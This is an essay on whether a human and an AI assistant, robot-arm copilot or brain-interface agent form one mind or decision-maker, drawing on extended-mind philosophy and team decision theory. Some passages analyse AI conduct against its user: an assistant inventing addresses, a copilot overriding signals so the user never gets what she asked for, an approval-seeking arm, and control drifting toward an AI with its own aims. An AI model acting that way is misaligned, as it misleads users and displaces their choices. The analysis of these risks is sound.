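An assistant also differs from Otto's notebook in that it composes answers its user has never seen, whereas Otto reads back what he wrote. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for this kind of hybrid creation, which they place between intended creation, steered from within, and extended processes. The assistant may also answer the same question differently on different days, in which case there is no settled answer for the user to believe before she asks. If beliefs require past endorsement, she does not yet believe most of what the assistant could tell her. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition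 and Extended Consciousness*, uses the same condition to limit "cognitive bloat", the worry that his view implies we believe everything on Google.

Adams and Maher propose a different condition, that the whole system must take responsibility for getting things right. In their version of the story, Otto goes to 11 East 53rd Street, finds no museum, phones to ask and corrects "East" to "West". If the notes he writes when drunk keep misleading him, he changes how he takes notes. If tremors make his handwriting illegible, he may give up the notebook. This condition suits a fallible assistant better than automatic endorsement does. By this standard, if an owner starts checking suppliers' addresses because she has learned that her assistant invents them, her checking strengthens the case for one system.

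Adams and Maher reply to the objection that Otto, not his notebook, does all the correcting. They say that Inga's memory doesn't correct itself either, and it is still part of her mind. That reply works for a notebook, but an AI assistant can also correct its user, and the two may disagree about what counts as a mistake.

*Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Clark, 2025) argues that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. This leaves open whether a particular person has incorporated a particular assistant. Clark's 2007 paper treats neural recalibration as the difference between incorporating a tool and merely using it. When macaques learned to reach for food with a rake, some nerve cells that had responded to objects near the hand began within five minutes to respond along the whole length of the rake. Clark concedes that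 the mental case is less clear, but suggests that a person has incorporated an information source when she takes its availability for granted in how she solves problems. In one experiment, people copying a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen looked at the pattern twice for each block, apparently because they memorised only its colour or its position at each glance. An owner who no longer tries to remember her suppliers' terms, because the assistant will provide them, may be doing something similar.

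### Coupling and constitution

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that the extended mind rests on a fallacy. They say Clark moves from the claim that something is coupled to a thinker to the claim that it is part of her thinking. But nerve cells are coupled to the muscles they control without being part of them. A rock wouldn't become part of a person's memory just because she always carried it and trusted it implicitly.

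Chalmers replies that the argument depends on parity, not on coupling alone. Adams and Maher add that nobody claims the road becomes part of the driver, only that the driver and the road together form a third thing. But they concede that coupling isn't enough. Their example is Nat, a bungee jumper who forms a tightly coupled system with his cord, although none of his thinking takes place in the cord.

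Adams and Aizawa propose that a process is cognitive only if it involves content that doesn't derive from a convention or from someone else's interpretation, and that, as a matter of fact, only brains carry out such processes. They argue that devices such as personal computers and phones process information differently from brains, because brains can handle language, recognise faces and drive cars, and these devices cannot. AI systems now do all three, which undermines the examples. But AI systems may still work quite differently from brains, and philosophers disagree about whether the words these systems produce have any content of their own.

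Robert Rupert defends a simpler view, embedded cognition, on which people depend heavily on tools when they think, but the thinking itself takes place in the organism. He points out that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For example, people remember words better when they have produced them themselves, and old associations interfere with new ones. Chalmers replies that if such details were essential to thinking, only creatures built like us could think. Kirchhoff notes in *Extended cognition and constitution* that the debate is at an impasse because arguments from parity either count too many things as thinking or depend on a level of detail that the two sides can't agree on. Rupert's view seems sufficient for the invoice program, since it explains why the owner does worse without the program and doesn't require a joint mind.

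Orestis Palermos argues that two things form one cognitive system when each continuously affects the other, so that we can no longer separate one's outputs from the other's inputs. Experiments on sensory substitution show that such a loop can achieve a lot through a poor channel. Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues fitted blind people with a grid of blunt pins that pressed a camera's image onto their backs. At first they felt only a tingling, but with practice they ducked when someone threw a ball at them. Clark says it seems crucial that the users controlled the camera themselves. Delay also matters. When Carmena and colleagues inserted a robot arm between a monkey's brain implant and its cursor, the arm added a delay of 60 to 90 milliseconds, and the monkey needed two days of practice to regain its fluency. The approval button provides feedback, since each answer affects the next proposal,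 but the owner and the program take turns, and we can still tell which of them sent what.

Richard Heersmink thinks integration is a matter of degree and has several dimensions. These include the direction in which information flows, the reliability and durability of the link, the user's trust, how effortlessly she uses the tool and understands its output, how well it fits her individually, and how much it changes her abilities. A phone assistant might score high for access and individual fit but lower for deserved trust. Heersmink's approach explains why the single-criterion tests conflict, but it doesn't specify the point at which two systems become one.

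### Faster links and consciousness

Clark and Chalmers argued that beliefs can extend into the world but allowed that conscious experience might depend only on what happens inside the body. In 2009, Clark suggested that this might be because consciousness requires very fast coordination among nerve cells, and the body outside the brain filters out signals that change so quickly. If so, a slow link could support a shared memory but not a shared experience.

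Chalmers briefly proposed a similar explanation based on bandwidth, but Karina Vold's objection changed his mind. Vision already carries a great deal of information from objects to the eye. Attention limits how much of it we can use, but the same limit applies to information already inside the brain. Chalmers now thinks that consciousness requires information that is directly available for controlling thought and action. The address in Otto's notebook is not directly available, because it has to pass through his eyes and visual cortex first. It can still be part of what Otto believes, because a belief only has to be available to consciousness, which can then guide action.

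Chalmers contrasts Otto with Clark's imaginary Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it when someone connects an external circuit to her brain. He notes that Adams, Aizawa and Rupert all accept that thinking can extend beyond the brain in cases like this, but deny that it can do so through ordinary perception and action. A phone assistant resembles Otto's notebook, however much text it displays. An implant that fed a machine's results directly into the brain would resemble Diva's circuit, even if it delivered only a few bits a second. The cursor implants of the previous section fall between the two, since commands leave the brain through electrodes but the results come back through the eyes.

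### Divided and joined brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Beginning in the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested these "split-brain" patients by flashing pictures to one side of the visual field, so that only the opposite hemisphere received them. When a picture appeared on the left, a patient typically said he had seen nothing, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. But his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the pictured object.

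The hemispheres could still communicate. In one experiment, researchers showed a red or green light to only the right hemisphere and asked the patient to name the colour. When he guessed wrong aloud, he frowned or shook his head and then corrected himself. Apparently the right hemisphere produced the frown and the left used it as a clue. Researchers call this cross-cueing. With two possible colours, the frown conveys at most one bit, as much as an error-free approval button.

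Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two split-brain patients could indicate whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in their visual field, by speaking or with either hand. The patients couldn't compare objects on opposite sides, however, and the researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but not consciousness. Gazzaniga, Lukas Volz and others replied that cross-cueing, and the partial control each hemisphere has over both sides of the body, could produce the same results. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in such a patient.

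A modest link between the hemispheres may be enough to coordinate them. In 2025, Tyler Santander and colleagues reported nearly normal coordination in a patient who had kept about a centimetre of the callosum, unlike in patients with a complete cut. But a centimetre of callosum contains a great many fibres, so this is no evidence that a link as narrow as a button could be enough.

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins born in Canada in 2006, are the opposite case. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay sensory signals to the cortex. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. Once, when Krista was eating ketchup, Tatiana, who dislikes it, tried to scrape it off her own tongue. Most of the evidence is observations like this one, and nobody has measured how much information the bridge carries. Philosophers also disagree about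 whether the twins share a single experience or have two similar ones with a common cause. But the twins have different tastes and quarrel, and those who know them treat them as two people.

These cases suggest that bandwidth matters for sharing perceptual detail but is a poor guide to the number of agents. Split-brain patients generally pursue one set of aims in daily life despite losing the widest link between their hemispheres, while the Hogans have separate aims despite a direct neural link. The comparison with human-AI pairs is limited, because a patient's hemispheres share a body, deeper brain structures and a lifetime of experience, which may do more to unify the patient's behaviour than any cue that passes between them.

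### One cognitive system without one agent

Something can be one cognitive system without being one agent. A driver and a road may make up one cognitive system, but only the driver wants to reach San Jose. Clark and Chalmers conclude, however, that Otto himself is a coupling of organism and notebook. That coupling is one agent because Otto was the only agent to begin with and the notebook has no aims that could conflict with his. If an assistant works like a notebook, the owner has become a larger agent, and no new agent exists alongside her.

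A partner that pursues its own aims, or its maker's, is harder to treat as part of a single agent. Clark and Chalmers allow that an accountant may hold some of a client's beliefs, but the accountant can still cheat the client. Whether a pair has a single set of goals is therefore a separate question, which concerns how its members choose. Whether the pair has a single set of beliefs is also a separate question. Chalmers describes the writing of *The Extended Mind* as a cognitive process spread between himself, Clark, their notes and their computer files, but according to a note under the title, their names appear in order of how strongly each believed the central thesis.

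## When can the pair be modelled as a single decision-maker?

An owner and her invoice program can be modelled as a single decision-maker if one set of beliefs and goals explains what both of them do. This is easiest when they already have the same goals and differ only in their information.

### Members who share a goal

In their team theory, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members have the same preferences but each see a different part of the situation. In the original theory, the members act only once. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) extends it to teams whose members act repeatedly and send each other messages.

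*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a closely related problem, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every member receives its own observation and picks an action. The combined actions determine, with some randomness, the next state of the world and a reward that all members share. Each member's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations that member might receive, and the problem is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. With only one member, this is an ordinary POMDP, the standard model of a single decision-maker with incomplete information.

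In the invoice case, only the owner knows which task she wants, while the program has read the invoice. Let both receive a reward of 1 if the program does the task she wants and 0 otherwise.

Pynadath and Tambe prove that such a team reduces to one decision-maker if sending messages carries no penalty and messages arrive instantly, arrive intact, and can contain everything the sender has observed. Sharing everything never does worse than holding information back, because each member can ignore the extra information and act as it would have without it. When the members share everything, they all have the same information, so a single agent with all their sensors and actions could do exactly what they do.

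A narrow interface breaks these conditions. Low bandwidth keeps the owner from sending everything she knows, latency delays her messages, and unreliability garbles them. Reading and answering also take up her attention. These limits would not matter if both members could observe the whole state of the world, because they would then have no information to exchange, but the program cannot observe what the owner wants.

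Bernstein and colleagues show that planning becomes much harder when the members can't pool what they see. For a single decision-maker with incomplete information, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more members, the problem is NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time and that the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Where exponential growth gives 2⁴ = 16 steps, doubly exponential growth gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

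The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Two agents each learn the position of one square on a grid, but not the other's, and each names a tile for their own square. They lose a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. An agent who saw both squares would need only two tiles that fit. The separated agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a tile for every square. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, revealing the positions takes only 40 steps, but the plan has to cover more than a million squares.

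Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that letting the members communicate did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they considered. Pynadath and Tambe get the lower, single-agent complexity only when communication is free and complete. These results describe how hard it is to find the best plan in the worst case, and many real pairs face easy cases. The invoice problem is easy enough to solve by hand, but the owner and her program would still do worse than a single agent.

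### How much a few bits achieve

If the owner can send k bits before the program has to act, she has 2ᵏ possible messages. The program can respond to each message with one task, so it can choose the right task for at most 2ᵏ of her eight possible wishes. If all eight are equally likely, the best success rate is the smaller of 1 and 2ᵏ/8. This is 12.5 per cent with no message, 25 per cent with one bit, 50 per cent with two bits and 100 per cent with three.

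A single yes-or-no answer is enough to reach the 25 per cent success rate. The program asks "Pay it?" and pays if she says yes. If she says no, it tries one of the other seven tasks. It succeeds in the one case in eight where she wants to pay and, on average, in one of the other seven, which makes two in eight. If one answer in ten flips on the way, the rate falls to 22.5 per cent.

The program in the example keeps asking until she approves, so with a reliable button and enough time it always succeeds. If it proposes the eight tasks one at a time in random order, it needs 4.5 answers on average. If it asked whether the task was among a given four, and kept halving the list until one task remained, it would need only three. A narrow interface therefore keeps the pair from matching a single decision-maker only when the necessary answers can't arrive before the program has to act.

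The formula also depends on the eight tasks being equally likely. In general, the best success rate is the combined probability of the 2ᵏ most likely tasks. After a year, the program's first proposal is right 98 times in 100, so it could act without asking and come within two percentage points of the success rate of a single agent who knew which task the owner wanted. A pair can thus behave almost like one decision-maker even when its members exchange hardly any information, provided one can predict the other.

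### The coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, describe a team as one decision-maker even when its members can't tell each other everything. They imagine a coordinator that knows only the information all the members share. The coordinator gives each member a rule, called a prescription, for turning that member's private information into an action.

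In their example, two controllers each see a common signal and a private one, all either 0 or 1, and then choose between two actions. A controller can face four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and the two together have 16 × 16 = 256. The coordinator sees the common signal and then chooses a rule for each controller that assigns an action to each value of its private signal. There are 2² = 4 such rules for each controller, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The coordinator compares these 16 pairs for each value of the common signal, which makes 32 comparisons instead of 256. It still finds the best strategy, because every pair of controller strategies corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

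The same method works over many steps. The coordinator then faces an ordinary POMDP, in which it tracks the probability of each state of the world given everything the members have shared. No one has to act as the coordinator, since each member also has the shared information and can work out its own prescription.

For a single invoice and a single answer, the coordinator might tell the owner, "Press yes if you want to pay, and no otherwise", and tell the program, "Pay on yes, query on no." The coordinator has one set of beliefs and one goal, and it succeeds 25 per cent of the time, as does the best pair. It knows only what both members know, so it doesn't know what the owner wants, whereas the single decision-maker under free communication knows everything that either member knows.

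Latency makes the coordinator's task harder. The longer the delay before members share their observations and actions, the more private information each has, and the more cases a prescription has to cover. Suppose every observation and action is again 0 or 1. The coordinator then has 4 possible rules for each member with a delay of one step, 256 with two steps, and about 4.3 billion with three.

### Learning what a person wants

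*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this construction to a person and a robot. Both aim to maximise the person's reward, but only she knows what she finds rewarding. If she wants coffee, the robot tries to get her some but does not want to drink it itself. Her preference, written θ, is the only private information in the game, so the coordinator needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's beliefs about θ.

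In one example, a person wants a mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

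If she makes two staples and the robot then makes ninety, she receives 92 × (1 − θ). If she makes one of each and the robot then makes fifty of each, she receives 51 whatever θ is. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Her action sends the robot one of three possible messages, which carries at most 1.6 bits, and the best joint plan uses those bits to give the robot the information it most needs.

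### A planner who does not exist

In both constructions, the single agent is a fictional planner who chooses the rules for both members in advance. A real pair fits this description only if its members value outcomes in the same way, start from the same model of the world, remember what they have shared, and follow matching rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their optimum as what the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned her own preference. They call programming both actors in this way "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest that the result might help in training people to teach robots.

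The owner and the program can easily end up with rules that don't match. Under one code, yes means "pay" and no means "query", and another code reverses these meanings. Either code gives a success rate of 25 per cent if both use it. If the owner uses one and the program the other, they never succeed, which is worse than having no button. Ordinary language usually prevents this, because people and programs share conventions about what yes means. But the conventions can fail, as they did when the owner took "settle" to mean a conversation.

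Members who improve their own rules one at a time may not find the best combination either. Suppose the program ignores the button and always pays, and the owner, having noticed, taps at random. They succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, and neither can improve this alone, because careful taps would have no effect on the program and random taps give it no information to use. Nayyar and colleagues call such strategies person-by-person optimal and note that they generally aren't the best for the team.

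The number of options the planner must search is a further obstacle. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number at each step as the number of possible human actions raised to the power of the number of possible preferences, multiplied by the number of robot actions. With a yes-or-no button and eight tasks, this is 2⁸ × 8 = 2,048. With eight buttons it is 8⁸ × 8, or about 134 million. A wider interface allows a better outcome but gives the planner more to search. The paper's method is much more efficient, and it doesn't require the person to always choose the optimal action, which an owner who taps from habit would not do.

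The coordinator is therefore a good model of a pair whose members have settled on matching rules through practice or design. For other pairs, it gives only the best result they could achieve.

### Different goals and different beliefs

If the members want different things, the simplest way to give them one goal is to add up their preferences. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem recommends maximising a weighted sum

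w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ measure how much each party values an outcome and the weights say how much each party counts. A joint policy is Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. When both parties have the same beliefs, every efficient policy maximises some such sum with fixed weights. A pair that follows one then has a single goal, although it may be a compromise that neither member would have chosen alone.

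*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that modelling two parties as a single decision-maker fails when they have different beliefs. In its example, Alice and Bob build a robot to divide a cake on behalf of them both. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy. A robot that weighs their expected values in a fixed proportion cannot carry out that policy.

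In an efficient policy, each party's weight changes with the evidence:

new weight ∝ old weight × the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, and the robot gives Alice the cake. In effect, they have made a bet that the robot settles. Alice and Bob each expect 27, but they can't both be right. One of them will get nothing, and together they will get 30 instead of the 40 that equal halves would have given them. The policy is efficient only by the estimates Alice and Bob hold when they agree to it.

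The same mathematics could apply to an owner and an AI system with its own aims. Suppose the owner wants to pay suppliers as late as possible, while the system aims to keep them happy. She estimates a 20 per cent chance that a late payment will draw a complaint, and the system's estimate is 80 per cent. Under an efficient policy, each complaint multiplies the system's weight relative to hers by four, so after ten complaints in a row its relative weight is about a million times greater. Control would thus drift towards whichever member predicts better. An owner who expects her AI system to become the better forecaster therefore has a strong reason to give its aims no weight from the start. A weight of zero stays at zero, so the policy would have her goal as its only, fixed goal.

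Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and still disagree. He calls this assumption critical and admits it is unrealistic when one party has seen things the other hasn't. An owner who learned that her program had been right about the complaints would probably change her own estimate. If the two came to agree, the weights would stop changing. A narrow interface makes agreement harder to reach because the program can show her only a little of its evidence and she can send back even less of hers. It also makes a jointly efficient policy harder to carry out, since Critch assumes a machine that receives all the relevant observations itself.

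Even when the weights shift, we can still describe an efficient policy as the choice of one agent. Critch does this by imagining a hidden coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the world works as Alice believes and her values are the right ones. If it lands the other way, Bob's beliefs and values are the right ones. An agent that didn't know how the coin had landed, and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, would choose exactly as the efficient machine does. This agent's goal is always to do whatever is right, but its opinion of what is right changes with the evidence. An observer who assumed the machine had a fixed mixture of Alice's and Bob's preferences would therefore predict it badly.

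### Tests that start from behaviour

So far we have assumed that we know the members' goals, but for a real pair we may have only a record of what it did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining a system mechanically (the physical stance) and explaining it through beliefs and goals (the intentional stance). People find the physical stance more helpful for planets and the intentional stance more helpful for animals. We take the intentional stance towards a pair if it helps us predict what the pair does, and a narrow interface matters only if it makes the pair's actions fit together badly. The same pair can be treated as one agent for some purposes and two for others. Suppliers who imagine a single bookkeeper treat the pair as one agent, but someone who wants to know why the owner refused a proposal needs to think about two parties.

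Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the two stances into a calculation. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a system is an agent:

odds after observing = odds before × (probability of the behaviour if it is an agent / probability of the behaviour if it is a device).

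They illustrate this with the paths of an object in a simple grid world. To apply it to a human-AI pair, we first have to decide where to draw the boundary. The pair may score highly as an agent, and so may the owner alone, since both results can hold at once. To test whether the pair is better described as one agent or two, we could add a rival hypothesis in which two optimisers exchange one bit at a time. If the owner has approved everything, this hypothesis and the one-agent hypothesis may fit the record equally well. The answer then depends on our prior odds, which would usually favour the simpler description. The owner's refusals are the most informative part of the record, because a single optimiser would seldom reject its own proposals.

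*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would change how it chooses if its choices had different effects. The paper derives an algorithm for detecting this kind of adaptation in data. Suppose the bank starts charging €50 for every partial payment. If the owner notices and refuses all partial payments, the pair has adapted and counts as an agent by this definition, even if the program goes on proposing them. Now suppose an engineer swaps the meanings of the two buttons and tells the owner. If she swaps her answers, she has adapted to a change in what her own taps do, so she is also an agent by herself. Whether the program is one too may depend on whether we count retraining as adaptation.

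A narrow interface makes the pair adapt more slowly and crudely. The owner can block partial payments one at a time but can't explain the fee through the button. A tester who watched for only a day might see no change.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises two objections to the method of Kenton and colleagues, which uses causal diagrams with additional "mechanism variables" that determine how the ordinary variables behave. First, their algorithm finds an agent in a diagram with these variables and none in a diagram without them, although the two diagrams represent essentially the same situation. Second, the algorithm assumes that some variables represent agents' utilities. This is a serious problem for human-AI pairs, because an analyst who draws one utility for the pair, or one for each member, has already largely decided whether the pair is one agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*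 instead proposes a continuous measure, based on how accurately behaviour can be predicted by assuming a goal. A pair could then be more goal-directed than one of its members and less goal-directed than the other.

In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), David Krakauer and colleagues treat an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future, whether or not it has goals. A pair could meet this definition when its members do not. Suppose the owner and the program each hold one random bit and swap bits at every step. Neither member's current bit reveals anything about that member's next bit, but the two bits together determine both bits at the next step. The pair therefore carries two bits forward, while each member alone carries none. If they keep their bits instead, each carries one forward, and the pair carries no more than the two do separately.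 If the members affect each other only through messages across the interface, and chance affects each of them separately, the pair can carry forward at most what the members carry separately plus the number of bits that cross between them.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, applied this idea to a simulated user, an AI system and the user's environment. When they gave the machine a strong influence on the user and made it slow to change, the mutual information between user and machine remained high, and they concluded that the two were acting as a cohesive unit. When the machine had almost no influence on the user, the mutual information rose and then fell. Measurements of the direction of information flow showed that the machine learned from the user but the user learned almost nothing from the machine, which they called parasitic. However, they set the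 strength of each influence by hand, so the simulations show how the measures respond to close coupling but not whether real users become so closely coupled. They also treated latency as negligible and have not yet calibrated the model with data from real people.

Shared information can also mislead, because it doesn't require a live connection. A program that has learned the owner's habits shares much information with her even after someone cuts the link. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), which studies patterns in simple computer-generated worlds, makes a similar point about exact copies, which no comparison of their contents can tell apart. It proposes changing one part and seeing what else changes. If the owner learns this morning that a supplier is a fraud, nothing in the program changes until she taps, and then it receives at most half a bit through her noisy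 button. Under this approach, individuals can also split and merge by degree, depending on a parameter the analyst varies, so the owner and her program could count as one individual at one setting and two at another.

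## Whose intention is carried out when the machine fills in the details?

When the owner of the invoice program chooses "query it with the supplier", the program writes nearly all of the email. Similarly, when someone steers a robot arm with a joystick or a brain implant, software turns her few rough signals into a smooth reach and grasp. Engineers call this shared autonomy, in which a person and a program control a machine at the same time, and the program infers her goal from her commands and helps her reach it.

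### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier methods of assistance are versions of one rule:

final command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × machine's command,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the machine's share of control. Suppose a woman wants a robot arm to fetch a bottle straight ahead, but pushes the joystick askew, so that she commands 6 centimetres a second to the right and 8 forward. The program predicts that she wants the bottle and proposes 10 forward. With α at 0.5, the arm moves 3 to the right and 9 forward. With α at 0.75, it moves 1.5 to the right and 9.5 forward. Her error in direction shrinks from 37 degrees to 18, and then to 9.

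Now suppose she wants a cup on her right and pushes the joystick that way at 10 centimetres a second, but the program still predicts that she wants the bottle. With α at 0.75, the arm moves right at 2.5 centimetres a second and forward at 7.5, so it goes mostly towards the bottle. To cancel the forward movement, she would have to pull back at 30 centimetres a second, which the joystick may not allow.

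A lot therefore depends on the prediction. The simplest method picks the object nearest to the arm, but the arm's starting point also helps. Say the bottle is 40 centimetres from the starting point and the cup is 20. The arm has moved 15 centimetres and is now 26 from the bottle and 12 from the cup. The cup is nearer, but reaching it by this route takes 27 centimetres instead of 20, while reaching the bottle takes 41 instead of 40. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that a path becomes exponentially less likely as it becomes less efficient. If both goals were equally likely at first and every 5 centimetres of detour divides a goal's likelihood by e, the odds favour the bottle by e^(6/5), or about 3.3 to 1.

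Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how much control a program should take when acting on its guess. Eight students moved their own arms to make a robot grasp one of two objects. In the "timid" mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence, but it never took full control. In the "aggressive" mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 30 seconds longer when the robot's plan was wrong, and errors did the most harm in the aggressive mode. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive mode saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases.

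One paper describes the aim of assistance as executing "what the user actually wants rather than what the user commands". But the program can infer what the user wants only from her commands and its own assumptions. This does not give the program licence to ignore her, because she can object. When the robot headed for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control.

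Designers disagree about how much room to leave for such objections, and about what to infer when a user sends no command. In *SAPS* (2026), which blends a person's commands with those of a pretrained robot program, the robot has full control whenever the person sends nothing. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps α, the machine's share, at 0.8 so the user always has some control. But if her commands and the machine's are equally fast, a share of 0.2 lets her turn the arm only about 14 degrees at most from the machine's course, unless her resistance also lowers α. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), which applied blending to brain-controlled robot arms, set a minimum share for each user and raised it when her command differed greatly from the machine's, so that she could break away from the machine's course.

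### AI copilots for brain interfaces

In 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published a test of shared autonomy with a brain interface that needs no surgery. UCLA Samueli's announcement, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), describes four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. One program decoded these signals into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. Another, the copilot, inferred what the participant was trying to do and helped them do it.

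In one task, participants moved the cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used the arm to move four blocks to designated places on a table. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with it and could not finish the task without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández says this participant's cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot. He also points out that the study had only one patient and that its tasks did not resemble everyday activities.

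The researchers chose the targets, so they knew when the cursor had gone to the wrong one. Outside the laboratory, only the user knows what she wants, and a high success rate can hide that her signals have no effect. Suppose a copilot fetches drinks for someone who wants coffee nine mornings in ten and tea on the tenth, and the decoder reads her choice correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the copilot also takes her habits into account, it starts with odds of 9 to 1 for coffee. When the decoder reads "tea", the odds fall to 9 × 3/7, or almost 4 to 1 for coffee. With one reading each morning, the copilot therefore always brings coffee. It is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the decoder alone, but she never gets tea. The decoder would have to read "tea" three times in a row before the copilot brought it.

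A test that uses every target equally often avoids this problem, because habit then gives the copilot no advantage. If the copilot doesn't know which target the researchers have assigned, it can reach the right one reliably only by using the participant's signals. Success on such a test is good evidence that a copilot can help someone pursue a goal from a known list. It doesn't show what happens when the participant changes her mind halfway, or wants something unusual or something the copilot has not considered.

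### Neuralink's participant and Grok

With a copilot of this kind, the user sees the movement as it happens and can resist it. An agent that takes on a whole task gives her fewer chances to step in. On 29 October 2026, Neuralink published an account of 72 hours its engineers had spent at the home of a participant in its speech trial, a man who can no longer speak. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, an enthusiast site's summary of the company's post, lists eight functions they built there, including the Grok agent mentioned earlier. The participant thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and Grok carries it out on the computer by itself.

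The participant previously pressed a physical button to start and stop the decoding of his speech. Now software infers from his brain activity when he is trying to speak. This helps people who are losing control of their muscles, but it also removes a deliberate act that separated the words he meant for the machine from the rest. The decoder must then identify the words before Grok works out what he is asking for and chooses the steps.

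If errors are independent, a ten-word instruction has about a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong word at the 5.8 per cent error rate that Neuralink reported for one participant in the speech trial. A language model can repair many such mistakes from context, but it can't easily repair "tell Anna I can come" when he meant "can't", because both sentences make sense. If he has to confirm the decoded task, as Jiang's standard of user-confirmed content would require, he can catch this error before Grok sends the message, but he still won't have confirmed the steps Grok chooses afterwards.

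According to Chip.pl, the new functions are prototypes tested with one participant, and Neuralink has published no detailed figures for their speed, accuracy or reliability. The demonstration therefore shows that the arrangement is possible, but not how often Grok does what the participant intended. Neuralink presented it as showing what a faster link between brain and computer would allow, but it shows equally well how much an agent can do with a slow one. By the earlier estimate of one bit per character, a ten-word instruction contains only about 50 bits.

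### Should a prosthesis count as an agent?

In *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017), Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues argue that a device should take a large part in such decisions. An advanced artificial arm can have many sensors and more than 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Its user usually controls it through a few muscle signals, which a conventional controller converts into movement by a fixed formula. The arm can therefore do far more than the user can tell it to do. Pilarski and colleagues propose to close this gap by making the arm an agent, a system that pursues its own goals.

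Pilarski and colleagues call the user of a prosthetic arm the director and the arm the assistant, and treat agency as a matter of degree. A mechanism with fixed responses has the least. An assistant has more if it adapts over time, has a goal, treats the director as someone who also adapts, or treats her as someone with goals. It might aim to win her approval, and might also have goals she can override, such as keeping its motors from overheating. As the two work together, they build up communicative capital, a stock of shared signals and expectations that lets each signal achieve more without a wider channel. For example, a twitch that at first meant only "close the hand" might come to mean "pick up the cup the way I like it".

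The argument is about what works best, so it doesn't depend on whether an arm can want anything. It remains a hypothesis, and Pilarski and colleagues describe further work that would test it. Their diagrams add the two partners' agency together to show the greatest performance they could reach, but leave open both the units of agency and the shape of the curve. Adding a goal can also make a partnership worse. An arm that seeks approval may learn which grasps its user tends to accept, and these may not be the ones she prefers, especially if she is tired of correcting it.

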